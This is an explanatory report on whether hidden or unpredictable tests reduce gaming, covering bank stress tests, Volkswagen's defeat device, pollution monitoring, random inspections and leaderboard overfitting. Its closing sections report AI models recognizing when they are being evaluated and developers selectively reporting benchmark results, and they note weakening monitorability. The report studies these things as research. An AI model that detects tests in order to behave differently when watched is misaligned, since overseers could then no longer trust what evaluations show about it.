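In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) model a decision-maker who publishes a list of possible rules and privately chooses one. Applicants prepare for the worst case, so they make an effort only if it will satisfy every rule on the list. In simulations where applicants behaved as the theory assumes, a moderate amount of ambiguity produced the best results. But adding a rule to a given list never reduces the effort qualified applicants need to be sure of passing, and often increases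 it. Hikri and Rosenfeld also found that hiding only the passing threshold, while publishing the weights, had a limited effect.

### What lenders did when they didn't know the rule

Leitner and Williams cite *Lending on hold* (Gissler, Oldfather and Ruffino, 2015) as evidence that uncertainty about regulation makes banks lend less. The paper examines a US rule on "qualified mortgages", which protects lenders from certain lawsuits if they have properly checked that the borrower can repay. The Fed proposed the rule in May 2011 without specifying the limit on a borrower's debt payments as a share of income. Lenders guessed that the limit would be between 36% and 43%. In January 2013, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued the final rule, which set it at 43%.

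Gissler and colleagues measured each lender's uncertainty by counting uncertain and negative words in more than 2,500 comment letters on the proposal. They compared the lenders' new mortgages before, during and after the period of uncertainty. Lenders whose letters showed more uncertainty made fewer loans while they waited and shifted away from loans in the 37% to 43% range, relative to the safest loans.

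The size of the effect depends heavily on which banks are compared. For loans in the uncertain range, a bank one standard deviation more uncertain than average cut its monthly number of new loans by 1.57 standard deviations. Among banks that had written letters, the cut was 0.15 standard deviations. The larger estimate is based on treating every bank that didn't write as having no uncertainty, and the banks that wrote were mostly large, so some of it may reflect other differences between large and small banks in those years.

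Lending also fell at every level of debt, including loans far below any limit that lenders expected. This would be surprising if uncertainty about the limit were the only cause, but banks were also unsure how much legal protection the rule would give them. Gissler and colleagues tried to isolate the rule's effect by using lawsuits that ended before 2004, since banks that had been sued had more to gain from legal protection. Those banks expressed more uncertainty in their letters and cut lending more, but they may also have differed in other ways that mattered after the financial crisis.

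The published version, Gissler, Oldfather and Ruffino (2016), is more cautious and calls the evidence "suggestive". A Federal Reserve staff note (2018) describes research on the mortgage rule's effect on lending as mixed. Consistent with Gissler and colleagues, *Trade Uncertainty and U.S. Bank Lending* finds that banks more exposed to uncertainty over the 2018–2019 trade war cut lending to firms generally, especially if the banks were short of capital.

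Neither episode involved a secret test. A lender waiting for a mortgage rule or the end of a trade dispute can postpone a loan until it knows more. A bank facing a permanently secret model gains much less by waiting, so it might cut lending less sharply but for longer.

A clear fall in lending wouldn't by itself show that secrecy does harm. In the illustration with a threshold of 0.5, the bank makes the risky investment and passes in 50% of cases when the model is public. When the model is secret and failing costs the bank 1, that share falls to 31%, yet society's gain doubles because the bank has given up only bad investments. When failing costs 3, investment falls to zero and society gains nothing. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need to know how the missing loans would have performed in a crisis, but the mortgage study measures only how many loans the banks made.

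## Do hidden or unpredictable tests reduce gaming in practice?

Gaming is hard to measure because a firm that does it well looks safe on the test. To detect it, a researcher needs a second measurement that the firm isn't trying to influence, such as a satellite image, a drive on a public road or a record of which borrowers eventually defaulted. Some studies with such a measurement examine how far firms exploited tests they knew in advance. Other studies examine whether firms behaved any better under random or unannounced inspections.

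### The published stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Barr's cautionary example, the published stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, is also the closest precedent for what the Fed has now done. By mid-2008, the two companies owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of US home mortgages. In 1992 Congress created a regulator for them, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO). Congress told OFHEO to base part of their capital requirement on a stress test that anyone with the data could rerun, so OFHEO published every equation and parameter. Its acting director, Mark Kinsey, told Congress in 1999 that "the model can't be a black box."

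The test took effect in 2002, and both companies reported more capital than it required for as long as it was in force. In September 2008 the government took them over, and the Treasury eventually gave them $187.5 billion.

In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen reran OFHEO's equations on a large set of mortgage records. Even with the true path of house prices and interest rates, the model predicted that only about 0.5% of the companies' standard 30-year mortgages would default within two years. The actual rate was about 2.0% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008.

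A miss that large could be due to ossification, because OFHEO's model may have gone stale, or to gaming, because the companies may have loaded up on mortgages whose risk the model understated. The evidence for ossification is strong. OFHEO fitted the model to mortgages made between 1979 and 1997 and never refitted it. In data from before 2000, a borrower who had put down less than 10% of the price was about four times as likely to default as one who had put down more than 40%. By the end of 2008, a model fitted to recent loans put that ratio at sixteen. When Frame and colleagues refitted OFHEO's own equations every quarter, using only the data available at the time, the forecast errors after 2006 fell by about half.

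The evidence for gaming is much thinner. An earlier draft, Frame, Gerardi and Willen's *Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure* (2013), stated outright that publication had let the companies take risks the model missed, such as loans to people with weak credit histories. The later version says only that publication would have allowed this. Neither version tests the claim, but three of the findings suggest that gaming was not the main cause:

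- The companies' new loans got only a little riskier on the measures that the model left out. One borrower in ten had a credit score below 650 in 1999, and below 625 in 2007.
- Adding credit scores and income documentation to the model barely changed its forecast of total defaults. If the companies had been piling into loans that were weak in these respects, it should have helped a lot.
- The stress test never determined how much capital the companies needed. Freddie Mac's requirement under the test stayed below 2.0% of its assets from 2003 to 2007, while a separate legal minimum required between 3.0% and 4.5%. Like a bank under the Fed's 2.5% floor, it gained nothing by pushing the test result lower.

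Some gaming may still have occurred. In the 2013 draft, accounting for the year each loan was made improved the forecasts for 2008, so lending may have loosened in ways the mortgage records don't show.

OFHEO's test had two other faults that a secret test could also have had. Its scenario had house prices rising by 2% over the first ten quarters and then falling 11% from their peak, whereas the real drop was 18%. The test also ignored loans that the companies had yet to acquire, and more than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. Frame and colleagues calculate that if both the scenario and the model had been corrected, the test would have shown the companies short of capital for these mortgages by late 2006, almost two years before the takeover.

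It is also unclear how far publication caused the model's ossification. Any change had to go through notice and comment, which was slow, though OFHEO still made some technical amendments in December 2006. OFHEO was also unusually weak. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. OFHEO depended on Congress for its annual budget, and one budget bill made its funding conditional on replacing its director. The Fed doesn't rely on Congress for its budget, so it may find its models easier to update.

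### Diesel cars that recognized the laboratory

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a much clearer case of gaming. Regulators used to measure a new car's exhaust in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers through a fixed, published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen installed software that recognized this sequence and switched the emission controls fully on. On the road the software turned them down, and some cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. The company admitted installing the software in about 11 million cars worldwide. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the gap by driving cars fitted with portable instruments on the road.

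Volkswagen's fraud depended on recognizing when a test was under way, not on a mistake in how regulators scored the exhaust. Keeping the emissions limit secret would not have stopped it. Every carmaker knew the limit and needed to know it to design an engine.

From September 2017 the European Union also required new models to pass a test on public roads, which it had begun preparing before the scandal broke. The rules for these drives are public, including the permitted ranges of speed and temperature. But traffic, weather and route make every drive a little different, so software can't simply match a drive to a stored pattern. In this report's terms, the road test is closer to a randomized test than a secret one, although the probabilities of different traffic conditions aren't published.

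Diesel models approved under the new rules emit far less on the road than their predecessors. It is unclear how much of this improvement came from unpredictable testing, because regulators also began to examine engine software more closely, and every carmaker had just seen Volkswagen face tens of billions of euros in fines and other costs. The early road tests were also lenient, allowing nitrogen oxide emissions of up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit.

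### A published calendar for measuring air

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the dates of some air pollution tests before the year begins. It requires counties to keep fine particles in the air below a legal limit, but measuring them every day is expensive. In 1993, it estimated that a site cost about $41,000 a year to run daily and $21,000 to run every sixth day. Many sites therefore measure only every sixth day, following the published calendar.

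*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used 13 years of satellite readings to compare particle pollution on monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 sites that followed a one-day-in-six monitoring schedule. Pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days. Weather and traffic don't follow a six-day cycle, so the difference is hard to explain without gaming.

Other comparisons support this reading. Zou found no gap around sites that measured every day, or around more than 800 monitors that mostly followed the same calendar but tracked pollutants with no legal limit. When the EPA retired a site, the gap there closed because pollution rose on the formerly monitored days. Pollution on the other days hardly changed, which suggests that polluters had been briefly cutting emissions on test days rather than shifting them to other days.

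If pollution is 1.6% lower on the one day in six that is monitored, the official average understates the true one by only about 1.3%. But the gap was above 7% when a county's pollution in the previous month had exceeded the level of the annual limit, 15 micrograms per cubic meter. Counties therefore gamed the monitoring schedule when they had most to gain from it. If a gap of 7% lasted all year and ground readings moved in step with the satellite's, a county with a true average of 15.9 would report 15.0.

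Local governments probably helped lower pollution on monitored days. They can issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy when the air is bad. Zou compared 6,232 warnings with the monitoring schedule and found that cities and metropolitan areas were about 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day. That implies the timing of about 100 warnings had more to do with the monitoring schedule than with protecting public health.

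At sites that measured one day in three, also on a calendar published by the EPA, the gap was below 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Measuring more often seems to have removed most of the gaming, presumably because holding down pollution every third day is more trouble. Zou cautions that some gaming persisted at one-day-in-three sites far from any daily monitor. Randomizing the calendar is another possible remedy, but Zou could not study it because the EPA had chosen a fixed cycle, partly to avoid the administrative cost of a random one.

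Unpredictable dates would also achieve little where the local government runs the monitor and can switch it off. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) checked whether shutdowns of more than 1,300 US monitors coincided with the county's own air quality alerts, which are based on the local government's forecasts. They found clusters of monitors with this pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 working paper, covers China, where outside companies run the monitoring stations. It documents a drop in air pollution around the time a city signs a contract with the company assigned to its stations. Both findings suggest that who controls the monitor matters as much as whether the date is secret.

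### European banks that run their own models

The Fed's critics worry about what banks will do once they can read its models. In Europe, banks supply the models themselves. The European Banking Authority sets the scenario and a common method, each bank projects its own losses, and supervisors then challenge the results.

In *Modeling Your Stress Away*, Niepmann and Stebunovs (2018) compared the European Banking Authority's 2014 and 2016 stress tests. They couldn't see the banks' models, so they used the loss rates the authority publishes for each bank, by country, year and type of loan, to estimate how each bank's projected losses responded to growth, unemployment and inflation. They could then apply a bank's estimated 2014 model to the 2016 test.

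Niepmann and Stebunovs found that banks whose projected losses would have risen most under the 2016 scenario tended to make the model changes that reduced those losses most. For example, suppose a bank's 2014 model would project losses of $3.0 billion under the 2014 scenario and $3.6 billion under the 2016 scenario, on the same loans. If the bank has revised its model by 2016 and reports $3.1 billion, the revision has removed most of the increase.

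Losses in the 2016 test would have been higher under the 2014 models, by an average of 1.7% of a bank's capital across all banks and 15% for the ten banks that gained most. For the bank in the earlier example, which has $12 billion of capital, that would be about $200 million and $1.8 billion.

Share prices rose more at banks whose model revisions had cut their projected losses more, but so did the cost of insuring those banks' debt against default. Investors therefore don't seem to have taken the revisions as good news about the loans. This pattern makes sense if they expected lower capital requirements and higher dividends, with no reduction in risk.

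The result is fragile, however. It rests on 50 observations, and the estimated models only approximate those the banks ran. Kok (2018), in *Discussion Modelling Your Stress Away*, reproduced the main finding for euro area banks while working at the European Central Bank. He then argued that gaming should be measured by changes in how strongly a bank's losses respond to the economy, since the average level of losses might change for other reasons. By that measure, a weak effect remained with the original economic variables. It disappeared with each of the five other sets of variables he tried, and in two of them it reversed.

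Niepmann and Stebunovs also report that the models' overall accuracy stayed about the same or improved slightly between the two tests, as we would expect if some banks were correcting models that had been too optimistic or too pessimistic. Their paper has since been published in a journal (2024), but Kok's objection still seems a good reason to treat the size of the effect with caution.

Supervisors may also have limited the damage. In preliminary work that Kok presented with his comments, banks that took the European test later took less risk, on most measures, than banks that didn't. He attributes this to the supervisors' scrutiny of the banks' models. The European evidence is therefore a warning about letting a firm write its own scoring model, particularly where supervisors don't check it closely. It can't show how much a bank would gain from reading a model it can't change.

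### What random inspections have shown

The best-known study of random safety inspections comes from California, where the workplace safety regulator, OSHA, chose some high-injury workplaces to inspect at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that OSHA had not inspected. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.5% and their cost by 26%, with no detectable change in employment, sales or credit ratings.

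A US Department of Labor review rates this evidence as moderate. The researchers didn't have the list from which OSHA drew the 409 inspected firms, so they built a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and other characteristics. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes the result more believable.

The study measures the effect of being inspected, though it is often taken as support for random inspection. Random selection helps the researchers measure this effect because it means OSHA wasn't picking workplaces that were about to improve anyway. But the study provides very little evidence about deterrence. Many of the comparison workplaces presumably faced some chance of a random visit too, so any extra care this prompted would be present in both groups and the comparison wouldn't detect it.

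Brazil's audit lotteries have the same limitation. From 2003, the federal government drew towns in public, alongside the national lottery, and sent teams of 10 to 15 auditors to examine how each had spent federal money over the previous three or four years. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) found 8% less corruption in towns that had been audited before than in towns facing their first audit. Both groups had the same chance of being drawn, so the 8% is the lasting effect of an audit and doesn't show whether the lottery itself reduced corruption.

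The effect seems to come mainly from fear of punishment. A past audit raised the likelihood of later legal action by 20%, and Avis and colleagues estimate that legal consequences account for 72% of the fall in corruption. Mayors also seem to have learned from audits in neighboring towns. Where local media could report on them, each additional neighboring audit reduced corruption by 7.5%. But audits had no detectable effect on mismanagement, meaning irregularities that don't involve corruption. This matters for safety regulation, where many failures come from carelessness.

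A smaller Brazilian experiment tests deterrence more directly. Avis and colleagues report that in May 2009 the government told 120 towns it would draw 30 of them for an audit a year later. This raised their risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points. Zamboni and Litschig found that the share of local purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about 20%. The towns knew the odds and the date of the draw, but not which of them would be chosen. This is the best evidence here that a published lottery can change behavior before anyone is inspected.

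Audits that are certain and known in advance can also work. In an experiment by Benjamin Olken in Indonesia, which Avis and colleagues also summarize, some villages knew that auditors would check a local infrastructure project. Overall, about 24% of the reported spending was missing, and the certain audit cut this by 8 percentage points. Advance notice did little harm, probably because a village can't quickly hide that it has paid for materials it never received. By contrast, a factory can reduce its smoke for a day, and a car can switch on its emission controls in seconds. Surprise is therefore most valuable when a firm can improve its result temporarily and cheaply.

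### Surprise visits to hospitals

The Joint Commission, the main body that accredits US hospitals, inspects them without warning, although hospitals know roughly when the next visit is due. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Michael Barnett, Andrew Olenski and Anupam Jena, 2017) compared death rates among older patients at 1,984 hospitals. Of those admitted during inspection weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the three weeks before or after. After adjustment for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or about one fewer death for every 800 admissions. The gap was larger at major teaching hospitals.

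The improvement disappeared when the inspectors left, and measures such as patient safety indicators showed no significant change. Staff presumably took more care because someone was watching. Some patients survived who otherwise might not have, so this isn't gaming in the ordinary sense, but the inspectors still saw a better hospital than patients would find a month later. An unannounced inspection keeps a hospital from preparing in advance, but the hospital can still change its behavior while the inspectors are there.

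The study included no announced visits, so it doesn't show whether they would have worked less well. *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys* (Ehlers et al., 2017) reports a Danish trial in which public hospitals were randomly assigned to one kind of visit or the other. The unannounced visits were no better at detecting quality problems. This result may not carry over to other industries, because much of what accreditation inspectors check, such as written procedures and equipment, is hard to change during the notice period.

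### When inspectors choose better than chance

Random inspection also wastes some visits on places that don't need them, regardless of how firms react. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers worked with the pollution regulator to increase inspections at a randomly chosen group of industrial plants. According to J-PAL, a research network that runs such experiments, each plant in the group was guaranteed an inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter. That comes to about three a year, more than double the number in the comparison group.

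*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that compliance rose only slightly in an experiment that added random inspections. When inspectors chose which plants to visit, they concentrated on those they suspected of polluting most. Half of the plants got less than one visit a year, while the ones inspectors expected to be dirtiest could get ten. Using a model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would.

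Penalties help explain the difference. In an earlier version of the paper, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) estimated that the costs of regulation fell largely on extreme polluters, and that the average inspection in the experimental group cost a plant about half as much as an ordinary one. If the regulator rarely punishes moderate violations, the expected fine for them is low and more frequent random inspections don't deter them much, as with the speeding driver in the earlier example.

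In a newer study of OSHA, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) also found that a random inspection led to fewer serious injuries, with a reduction of 9%, or 2.4 injuries per inspection, over the next five years. They then used machine learning to predict which workplaces would benefit most from a visit. OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting those workplaces. A simpler rule, visiting the workplaces with the most expected injuries, would have prevented nearly as many.

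Both studies compare random inspections with targeted ones, not with announced ones, so neither tests whether surprise reduces gaming. They do show what a regulator loses by choosing targets at random. It may still want to keep a few random visits. The Gujarat inspectors chose plants better than chance would have, but their information about pollution was still poor, and a plant that learns what makes inspectors suspicious can try to avoid showing those signs. Random visits also provide unbiased data on the kinds of firm that inspectors would otherwise ignore, and Johnson and colleagues used such visits to work out how OSHA could target better.

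### Evidence about timing is not evidence about scoring

It helps to sort these cases by what they compare, because hiding the date of a test is quite different from hiding how the regulator scores the result.

| Evidence | What it compares | What it can tell us about |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | The same cars in the laboratory and on the road | A test that firms can recognize |
| Zou | Monitored and unmonitored days | A test date that firms know |
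| Danish hospital trial | Announced and unannounced visits | Hiding the date |
| US hospital study | Inspection weeks and other weeks | The presence of inspectors |
| Levine and colleagues; Avis and colleagues | Places with and without a past inspection | The effect of an inspection after it has happened |
| Duflo and colleagues; Johnson and colleagues | Random and targeted inspections | Who gets tested |
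| Frame and colleagues | A fixed published model and an updated one | Published scoring that goes stale |
| Niepmann and Stebunovs | The same banks' models in two tests | Scoring that firms control |

The Volkswagen and air monitor cases are fairly good evidence that firms and local governments will exploit a test they can predict, at least when they can change the result quickly and cheaply. It is less certain how much hiding the date helps. The road tests for cars came with other reforms, nobody tried a random schedule for the air monitors, and the Danish trial found no benefit.

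None of these studies isolates the effect of hiding how a test is scored. A study would have to compare firms under a hidden scoring method with similar firms under a published one, and measure their real risk separately. In most of the cases above, the standard was public. Carmakers knew the exhaust limit, counties knew the particle limit, and employers could read the safety rules. Even if surprise worked in those cases, that is not evidence for keeping a stress test model secret.

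The timing evidence does apply to one part of the stress test, the jump-off date. A bank that sells risky securities just before the test is doing much the same as a factory that cuts its smoke every sixth day, so an unpredictable date would make this window dressing harder. But hiding the model is meant to stop banks from buying underpriced assets and keeping them, and the timing studies are not relevant to that.

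The Fed's switch from mostly hidden models to published ones in October 2025 provides little evidence about whether secrecy reduces gaming. Every bank got the models on the same day, so there is no group of banks without them to use as a comparison. The freeze on buffers also gave banks little reason to game the first test after publication.

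## How long can a test stay secret?

For more than a decade the Fed kept its stress-test models mostly hidden but published each bank's results. Each result revealed something about the equations behind it, and a firm with enough results can work out a scoring model it has never seen. How long that takes depends mostly on how much each result reveals and how often the regulator changes the test.

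### What each score gives away

Suppose a safety regulator scores factories on five measures. It multiplies each measure by a secret weight and adds a secret fixed amount:

*Score = fixed amount + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅*

Suppose a regulator uses a secret formula that adds a fixed amount to a weighted sum of five measures. A factory scores 61. It raises its first measure by 10 points, leaves the others alone and scores 63, so the first weight must be 0.2. Four more changes, one measure at a time, reveal the other weights, and the original score then gives the fixed amount. Six exact scores are enough because the formula has six unknown numbers. If the regulator publishes the measures and scores of other factories, the factory can work out the formula from six sufficiently different ones without submitting anything itself.

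A pass-or-fail result reveals much less. At best, it rules out half of the formulas that still fit the evidence, which is one bit of information. Suppose the factory wants to know each weight as a share of the score it needs to pass, and each share could take a thousand values. There would be a million billion possible formulas, and identifying the right one would take at least 50 results, or 50 years at one test a year. If 95% of factories pass, it would take even longer, because such predictable results carry only about 0.29 bits each on average.

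A firm can pass a secret test without learning the whole formula. A factory that narrowly fails can make the cheapest change it can think of and try again, so a regulator has reason to limit attempts even if it reveals only whether a firm passed.

The regulator could also add random noise to the scores. If the noise typically moves a score by 2 points, the factory's estimate of the first weight becomes 0.2 give or take 0.28, which is too imprecise to use. But if the factory can submit each version 100 times and average the scores, the error shrinks to 0.028. Noise protects a secret only if the factory can make only a few submissions or the regulator gives repeat submissions the same noisy score.

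Each bank gets one stress test a year, so it can't resubmit at will, but banks see far more than a single score. In 2014 the Fed published projected loss rates for 30 banks and seven types of loan, or up to 210 numbers. The Fed's equations are more complicated than a weighted sum, and a bank knows only its own loans in detail, so the numbers gave rough clues about how the equations worked. Banks got these numbers for free, and the Fed published more every year.

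### Reusing a hidden set of questions

The organizers of machine learning competitions have studied this problem more closely than bank regulators have. In a typical competition, contestants write programs to predict, say, which borrowers will default. The organizer scores the predictions against hidden data and posts the scores on a leaderboard. Contestants can submit many times, and *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) warns that they may end up fitting their programs to the hidden data instead of getting better at the task.

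A contestant can score well on a hidden test without knowing anything about borrowers. Suppose the test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and the contestant submits 500 answer sheets filled in by coin flips. Each sheet will score close to 50%. The contestant reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below half, then takes the majority answer to each question across all 500 sheets. Every sheet now has slightly more right answers than wrong ones, and combining them adds up these small advantages. The final sheet scores about 71%, but the contestant would still get only 50% on new borrowers.

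| Random sheets submitted | Final score, 1,000 hidden questions | 10,000 questions | 100,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 51% | 50% |
| 100 | 60% | 53% | 51% |
| 500 | 71% | 57% | 52% |

The trick only requires knowing whether each sheet scored above half. A pass or fail result would work just as well as an exact score, so coarse results don't protect a hidden set from someone with hundreds of attempts. Making the hidden set larger gives much more protection.

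Blum and Hardt say that organizers had relied on rounding scores and limiting resubmissions, without much theory for deciding how far to go. Their remedy, the Ladder, posts a new score only when a submission beats the contestant's previous best by more than a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With 1,000 questions and a margin of 5 points, fewer than one in a thousand random answer sheets would beat a score of 50% by enough to change it, so the contestant learns almost nothing from the rest. However, an honest contestant who improves by 2 points sees no change either. Blum and Hardt tried the method on submissions from a real competition on Kaggle, a site that hosts such competitions, and found that the leaderboard remained useful.

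Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a related method in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). The tester has a public practice set as well as a hidden one. If a program scores about the same on both, say 84% on the practice questions and 83% on the hidden ones, the tester reports the practice score, which the contestant already knew. If the hidden score is much lower, say 71%, the tester reports it with some noise added, perhaps as 72%. Each correction uses up part of a fixed budget, and the tester stops answering when the budget runs out.

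The proof limits how much the answers can depend on any single hidden question. The limit is

*ε = 2B ÷ (σn),*

where *B* is the budget of corrections, σ the size of the noise and *n* the number of hidden questions. With ten corrections, noise of 2 percentage points and 10,000 questions, ε is 0.1. Replacing one hidden question would then make any particular series of answers at most about 11% more likely. A contestant can't learn much about individual questions from answers that depend on them so little. The tester can make the limit tighter by allowing fewer corrections, adding more noise or writing more questions.

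No version of this defense lasts forever. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) shows that the number of misleading submissions its method can handle grows only with the square of the size of the hidden set, so doubling the number of questions lets it handle about four times as many submissions. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), when contestants have several accounts, a Ladder leaderboard needs a hidden set that grows in proportion to the number of accounts, and halving the error takes about eight times as many questions. Firms that pool their results through the same consultant are much like a contestant with many accounts.

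Eventually the tester has to write new questions. The Fed would have to change its models instead, because its secret is a set of equations. Noise would work badly in a stress test. If it typically moved the capital ratio by 0.2 percentage points, a bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets could have to hold $200 million more or less capital for reasons unrelated to its loans. The statistical guarantees also cover only whether a score on the hidden questions would hold up on similar new ones, so they can't help a regulator whose questions or equations were wrong from the start.

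### How predictable the Fed's results became

Glasserman and Tangirala (2015), in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, compared the results of 18 banks in the 2012, 2013 and 2014 tests. A bank's projected dollar losses on each type of loan closely predicted its projected losses the next year, with a correlation of 0.96 between 2012 and 2013 and 0.99 between 2013 and 2014.

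These figures make the test look more predictable than it was, because they mostly reflect size. A bank with ten times as many mortgages as another will lose about ten times as much on them every year. Loss rates, which remove the effect of size, were correlated at 0.58 between the first pair of tests and 0.74 between the second. Excluding one extreme value, a projected loss of almost 50% on a small group of Goldman Sachs's business loans, raises the correlations to 0.84 and 0.90. Predictability also varied by type of loan. The correlation between 2013 and 2014 was 0.98 for credit cards but only 0.46 for business loans, which means one year's business loan loss rates explained about a fifth of the variation in the next year's.

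In 2014 the Fed published results for both an "adverse" and a "severely adverse" scenario. Each scenario specified 28 economic variables over nine quarters, or 252 numbers. For almost all of the 30 banks tested, though, loss rates in one scenario were close to a straight-line function of loss rates in the other. Bank of America's loss rates were a little more than 25% higher in the severely adverse scenario for all seven types of loan. For loans, then, the scenarios differed in little but severity, so a bank that could guess how severe the next scenario would be could guess most of what the Fed was hiding about it.

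Glasserman and Tangirala also checked whether the 2014 results surprised investors. Share prices the next day had no significant relationship with the banks' projected loss rates. This is weak evidence, because the Fed announced its decisions on dividend plans at the same time and unexpectedly rejected Citigroup's for reasons unrelated to its projected losses.

Later results looked less steady. Goldman's buffer rose and then fell sharply between 2023 and 2025, and the Financial Services Forum has cited research suggesting that the outcomes of such tests are inherently volatile. Both findings can be true, because a change that affects every bank alike doesn't lower the correlation. If a harsher scenario raised every bank's losses by 40%, the correlation between the two years would still be 1. The buffer also depends on the difference between two large numbers, projected losses and revenue.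 The bank in this report's running example has projected losses of $6.0 billion, revenue of $3.2 billion and a buffer of 3.3%. If its loss forecast is off by 10%, the buffer could be 2.7% or 3.9%.

A bank that can predict its own result may still not know how to game the test. Last year's loss rate is a good forecast for the loans a bank already holds, but the bank in the opening example needed to know whether the model would project 3% or 9% on a kind of loan it had never made, and its own past rate couldn't tell it that. It could look at the published rates of banks that do make such loans, but those rates are for broad categories such as "business loans", which includes loans to both bakeries and oil companies. The old secrecy probably hid the model's treatment of specific kinds of loans much better than it hid a bank's overall result.

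Glasserman and Tangirala suggested making the scenarios different in kind as well as severity, running many more of them, and modeling how trouble at one bank spreads to others, to keep banks from tuning their choices to one predictable test. The second market shock in the Fed's 2026 rules is a small step toward the first two. None of these changes requires a hidden model, since varied scenarios make it harder to find an asset whose risk the test understates, even for a bank that has read the equations.

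### Who can afford to reconstruct a model

Working out a hidden model costs a large bank about as much as a small one, but the large bank gains more from it. Suppose a team of analysts costs $15 million a year and finds a way to cut required capital by 0.3% of risk-weighted assets. If capital again costs an extra ten cents per dollar, a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets saves $300 million a year, while a bank with $50 billion saves $15 million and only breaks even. Secrecy would then stop smaller banks from gaming the test, but not the largest ones, whose failure would do the most damage.

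Smaller banks can share the cost. Glasserman and Tangirala mention that consulting firms and software vendors had already built a business on making stress tests routine. If ten banks split the $15 million, the break-even size falls to $5 billion. But they would be buying the same advice, so they would be more likely to crowd into the same assets. Some of the work is also free. Glasserman and Tangirala list five groups of economists who had built models of bank losses from public data, and one model's forecasts were significantly correlated with the Fed's results.

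There is a decent argument that secrecy favors large banks, but it is based on cost calculations, not on a comparison of how well large and small banks predicted the hidden models. Publishing the equations reduces large banks' advantage but doesn't eliminate it, because a bank still needs analysts to search the equations for errors. The best evidence that secrecy can favor the biggest firms comes from artificial intelligence.

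### Repeated tries at AI tests

Much of the text that AI models learn from comes from the web, so a test question posted there can end up in the training data along with its answer. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the questions on a test and has also memorized the answers to 20% of all the questions. It scores 68%, made up of 20% from memory and 60% of the remaining 80%. If the tester replaces every question with a new one of equal difficulty, the score drops to 60%, which shows that the leak had added eight points.

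Testers of AI models try to keep some questions, called held-out items, from developers so that nobody can train a model on them. A held-out item is safest before its first use, because sending it to a model that runs on the developer's computers can reveal it to the developer, even if it never appears online.

Even when a test uses fresh questions, a developer can try many versions of a model and publish the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask their own questions, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. There is no fixed list of questions to memorize, but the site let a few developers test several versions privately and withdraw the scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released its Llama 4 models.

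A developer can benefit from luck alone by testing many versions and publishing only the highest rating. If 27 versions are equally good and chance typically moves each rating by 10 points, the highest will be about 20 points too high on average, and the developer will appear to have made progress. A rule making every rating public would remove most of this advantage, because readers could see the other 26.

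Developers also learned from the questions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that even a limited amount of extra data from the site could more than double a model's score on ArenaHard, a set of questions drawn from the same source. It concludes that developers were fitting their models to the site rather than improving them in general. It also estimates that Google received 19.2% of all the data from the site and OpenAI 20.4%. Smaller developers and those that release their models openly got much less. A regulator's hidden test will create the same imbalance if it gives more feedback to firms that submit more models.

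### When the model suspects a test

An AI model may notice that it is probably in a test even if the tester replaces every question and allows only one attempt. Researchers usually call this evaluation awareness. Volkswagen's engineers had to program its cars to detect emissions tests, but a model can recognize a test without anyone programming it to. A model that has learned from millions of documents can pick up on clues such as an invented company name or an implausibly convenient chance to misbehave. Below, a model "suspects" a test when its written reasoning mentions the possibility or when researchers find signs of it in the model's internal activity. This definition leaves open whether the model experiences suspicion.

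The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, checks whether AI models recognize tests when it examines them before release. Its technical report of December 2, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), found that several of the properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected. In 96% of runs of a pre-release test, one of the models examined, Claude Mythos 5.2, considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's news article on the findings, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that an evaluator was reading its reasoning.

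Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported in June that test recognition in Chinese models had risen from almost nothing to near the US level within a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for instance, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was likely fictional.

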